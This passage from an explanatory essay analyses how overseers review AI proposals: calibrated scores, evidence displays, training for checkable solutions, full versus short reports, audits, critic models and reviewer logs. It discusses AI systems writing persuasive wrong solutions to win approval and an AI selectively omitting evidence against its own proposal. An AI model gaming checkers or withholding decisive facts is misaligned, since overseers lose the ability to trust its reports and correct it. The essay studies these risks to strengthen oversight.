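A confidence score is quicker to read than an explanation, and in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers of the explanations did. According to Hullman and colleagues, an overseer can act on the score alone if she knows nothing that the AI doesn't and the AI's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that things it gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. But if she knows that a colleague still uses one of the folders, she needs to see what the AI looked at before she can combine its findings with her own knowledge.

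In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a display that shows food scientists the evidence for an AI's answer before the answer itself. They first had five students use an ordinary chat window with tables of evidence beside it. The students tended to anchor on the answer and trust the tables too much. Errors could also be hard to see. When a user asked why spinach is good for gout, the system looked up gout but didn't recognise spinach as a food, and the only sign was a missing row in a table.

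Six people with food-science experience then used the new display. They examined evidence before seeing the answer, traced some discrepancies to their source, and used their own knowledge to spot gaps. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the display improved decisions. The researchers also found that nobody could verify information missing from both the retrieved evidence and the user's own knowledge. If the AI never looked for other copies of the backup, a list of its search results would help only an overseer who thought to ask about copies.

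### Training models to write checkable solutions

An AI's work is easier to oversee if its mistakes are easy to find. In the maze experiments, for example, explanations helped more when people could check them quickly. Developers could train models to make their work easy to check by using problems with known answers and giving someone only a short time to check each solution.

Suppose hurried checkers accept 70% of persuasive wrong solutions, 40% of correct but hard-to-follow ones and 90% of correct and clear ones. If the reward is the acceptance rate, a model that can't yet write clearly gets a higher reward for persuasive wrong solutions than for correct ones. If wrong solutions get no reward, any correct solution gets a higher reward than a wrong one, and clear correct solutions get the highest.

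Even this rule rewards solutions that people accept, whether or not they can check them. A correct answer stated confidently might be rewarded as much as one with every step laid out. To reward checkability, developers would have to plant errors in some solutions and see whether the checkers find them. They would also need problems with known answers, and a model whose solutions to those problems are easy to check might not produce easily checked solutions to the problems an overseer faces.

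The training experiments described above don't settle whether this would work. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, a better-informed grader made the answers more accurate, but nobody tested whether the arguments were easier to check. Details of training can also make output harder for people to check. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the original study's limit on program length did this by encouraging denser code.

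### A full report or a short one

An overseer might have a choice between two reports. The full report is forty pages long and doesn't mention until page 31 that the files include the only known copy of a backup. The other is one page long and starts with that fact because it could reverse her decision.

In the pure Shannon model, the overseer skips irrelevant pages without effort, and the order of the pages makes no difference. The short report can help her only by reducing the effort it takes to absorb each unit of information, and it does harm if it leaves out something that matters. Suppose it halves that effort but mentions only some harms, and she knows how many it misses but not which ones. As before, 10% of proposals are harmful, and a correct decision is worth 1 and a mistake 0.

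| Overseer | Report | Harms it includes | Harmful proposals caught | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | Full (λ = 0.4) | 100% | 26% | 92.4% |
| Hurried | Short (λ = 0.2) | 80% | 74% | 97.3% |
| Hurried | Short (λ = 0.2) | 30% | 24% | 92.3% |
| Unhurried | Full (λ = 0.2) | 100% | 94% | 99.3% |
| Unhurried | Short (λ = 0.1) | 80% | 80% | 98.0% |

The hurried overseer does much better with a short report that includes 80% of harms than with the full report. If the short report includes only 30%, she does about equally well with either. The unhurried overseer does better with the full report, because she would have found most of what the short one leaves out.

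If similar things are harder to tell apart, a short report also has to make a harmful case look different from a harmless one. Putting the correct file path at the top of the page may not help if it differs from a safe path by two digits. Readers are much less likely to miss a sentence like "This path leads to the customer database."

If prominent features direct attention, what comes first in a report matters more than the report's length. Moving the sentence about the backup to the top would then provide most of the benefit, even if the other pages stayed attached. The benefit might fade if every report opens with a reason to reject and most of these reasons turn out to be unimportant, because the overseer will get used to them and may start to skip them.

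None of the studies described so far compares these two reports. An employer could do so by testing long and short reports, each with the decisive fact either at the top or near the end. If position matters as much in the short reports as in the long ones, overseers are probably not just running out of time before they reach the fact. The test should include harms that the short reports leave out, or it will unfairly favour the short reports. It should also record what overseers do with the time they save, since those with a full queue may spend it on the next proposal.

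### Who decides what to leave out

When an AI shortens a report on its own proposal, it decides which evidence against the proposal the overseer sees, and she can't object to omissions she doesn't know about. Even a well-meaning adviser can have reasons to withhold facts, as the theory of optimal disclosure shows.

Shortening AI output can also remove information that someone needs later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* examines this problem in AI systems trained to account for how bad different mistakes are. Suppose an AI labels a case "reject" whenever the risk of harm is above 1 in 11. If the company later decides to accept risks of up to 1 in 3, it can't tell from the label which rejected cases now qualify, because the label covers both a 10% risk and a 90% risk. With a probability, it could apply the new threshold. But the paper also finds that a verdict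 with these preferences built in can be better when people find probabilities hard to process.

A forty-page report is open to the same objection, because the overseer will read only part of it and whoever decides the order of the pages has much the same power. The advantage of the full report is that somebody else can later find what she missed.

One reply is to layer the detail, with a short page on top that links to the full report. This preserves the information, but a hurried overseer may never open the report. Suppose the short page in the example includes 80% of harms. If it lists none for a proposal, the risk of harm falls from 10% to 2.2%. An overseer with λ = 0.4 stops reading whenever the risk is below 7.6%, so she approves the proposal without opening the full report. One with λ = 0.2 would look further, because her cutoff is 0.67%.

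Random audits check the AI's reports whether or not the overseer is curious about them. An auditor compares a random selection of short reports with the full reports and with records that the AI can't alter. The auditor has to check many reports to find rare omissions. If 10 reports in 1,000 leave out a decisive fact, auditing 50 gives about a 40% chance of finding at least one, and auditing 300 gives about a 97% chance. An audit after the event can't bring back a lost backup, but it can help the company judge how far to trust the reports.

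The company also has to be careful about which decisions it audits. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model people who suffer an extra penalty if they go against an algorithm's recommendation and turn out to be wrong. With the earlier payoffs of 10 for rejecting a harmful proposal and 1 for approving a harmless one, the overseer should approve only if the risk of harm is at most 1 in 11. If the AI recommends approval and she would pay an extra 5 for wrongly rejecting, her cutoff rises to

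(1 + 5) / (1 + 10 + 5) = 37.5%

She would then approve a proposal that she believes has a 30% chance of doing harm. Audits should therefore cover decisions that follow the AI as well as those that overrule it. McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest that the algorithm give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that people can use their own information without fear of the penalty.

A company could also have a second AI, a critic, read the full report and point out what the short one omits. If the writer and critic each independently miss 20% of decisive facts, both miss 4%. But similar training could easily lead them to miss the same facts. If the critic misses half of what the writer leaves out, both miss 10%. The critic's comments also take time to read. It could comment only when it finds an omission, but the overseer might then take the lack of comments as a reason not to check.

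Finally, the company can record what reviewers check as well as what they decide. A log of the pages they open, the searches they run and the time they take could show that nobody reaches page 31. It can't show what they understood, and reviewers who know they are being logged may open pages just to look diligent. The company could also use the log to keep hurried approvals out of its AI's training data, by excluding those from people who never opened the evidence. The remaining approvals would come mostly from cases that reviewers thought were worth checking, so the company would still need careful reviews of some randomly chosen routine proposals.
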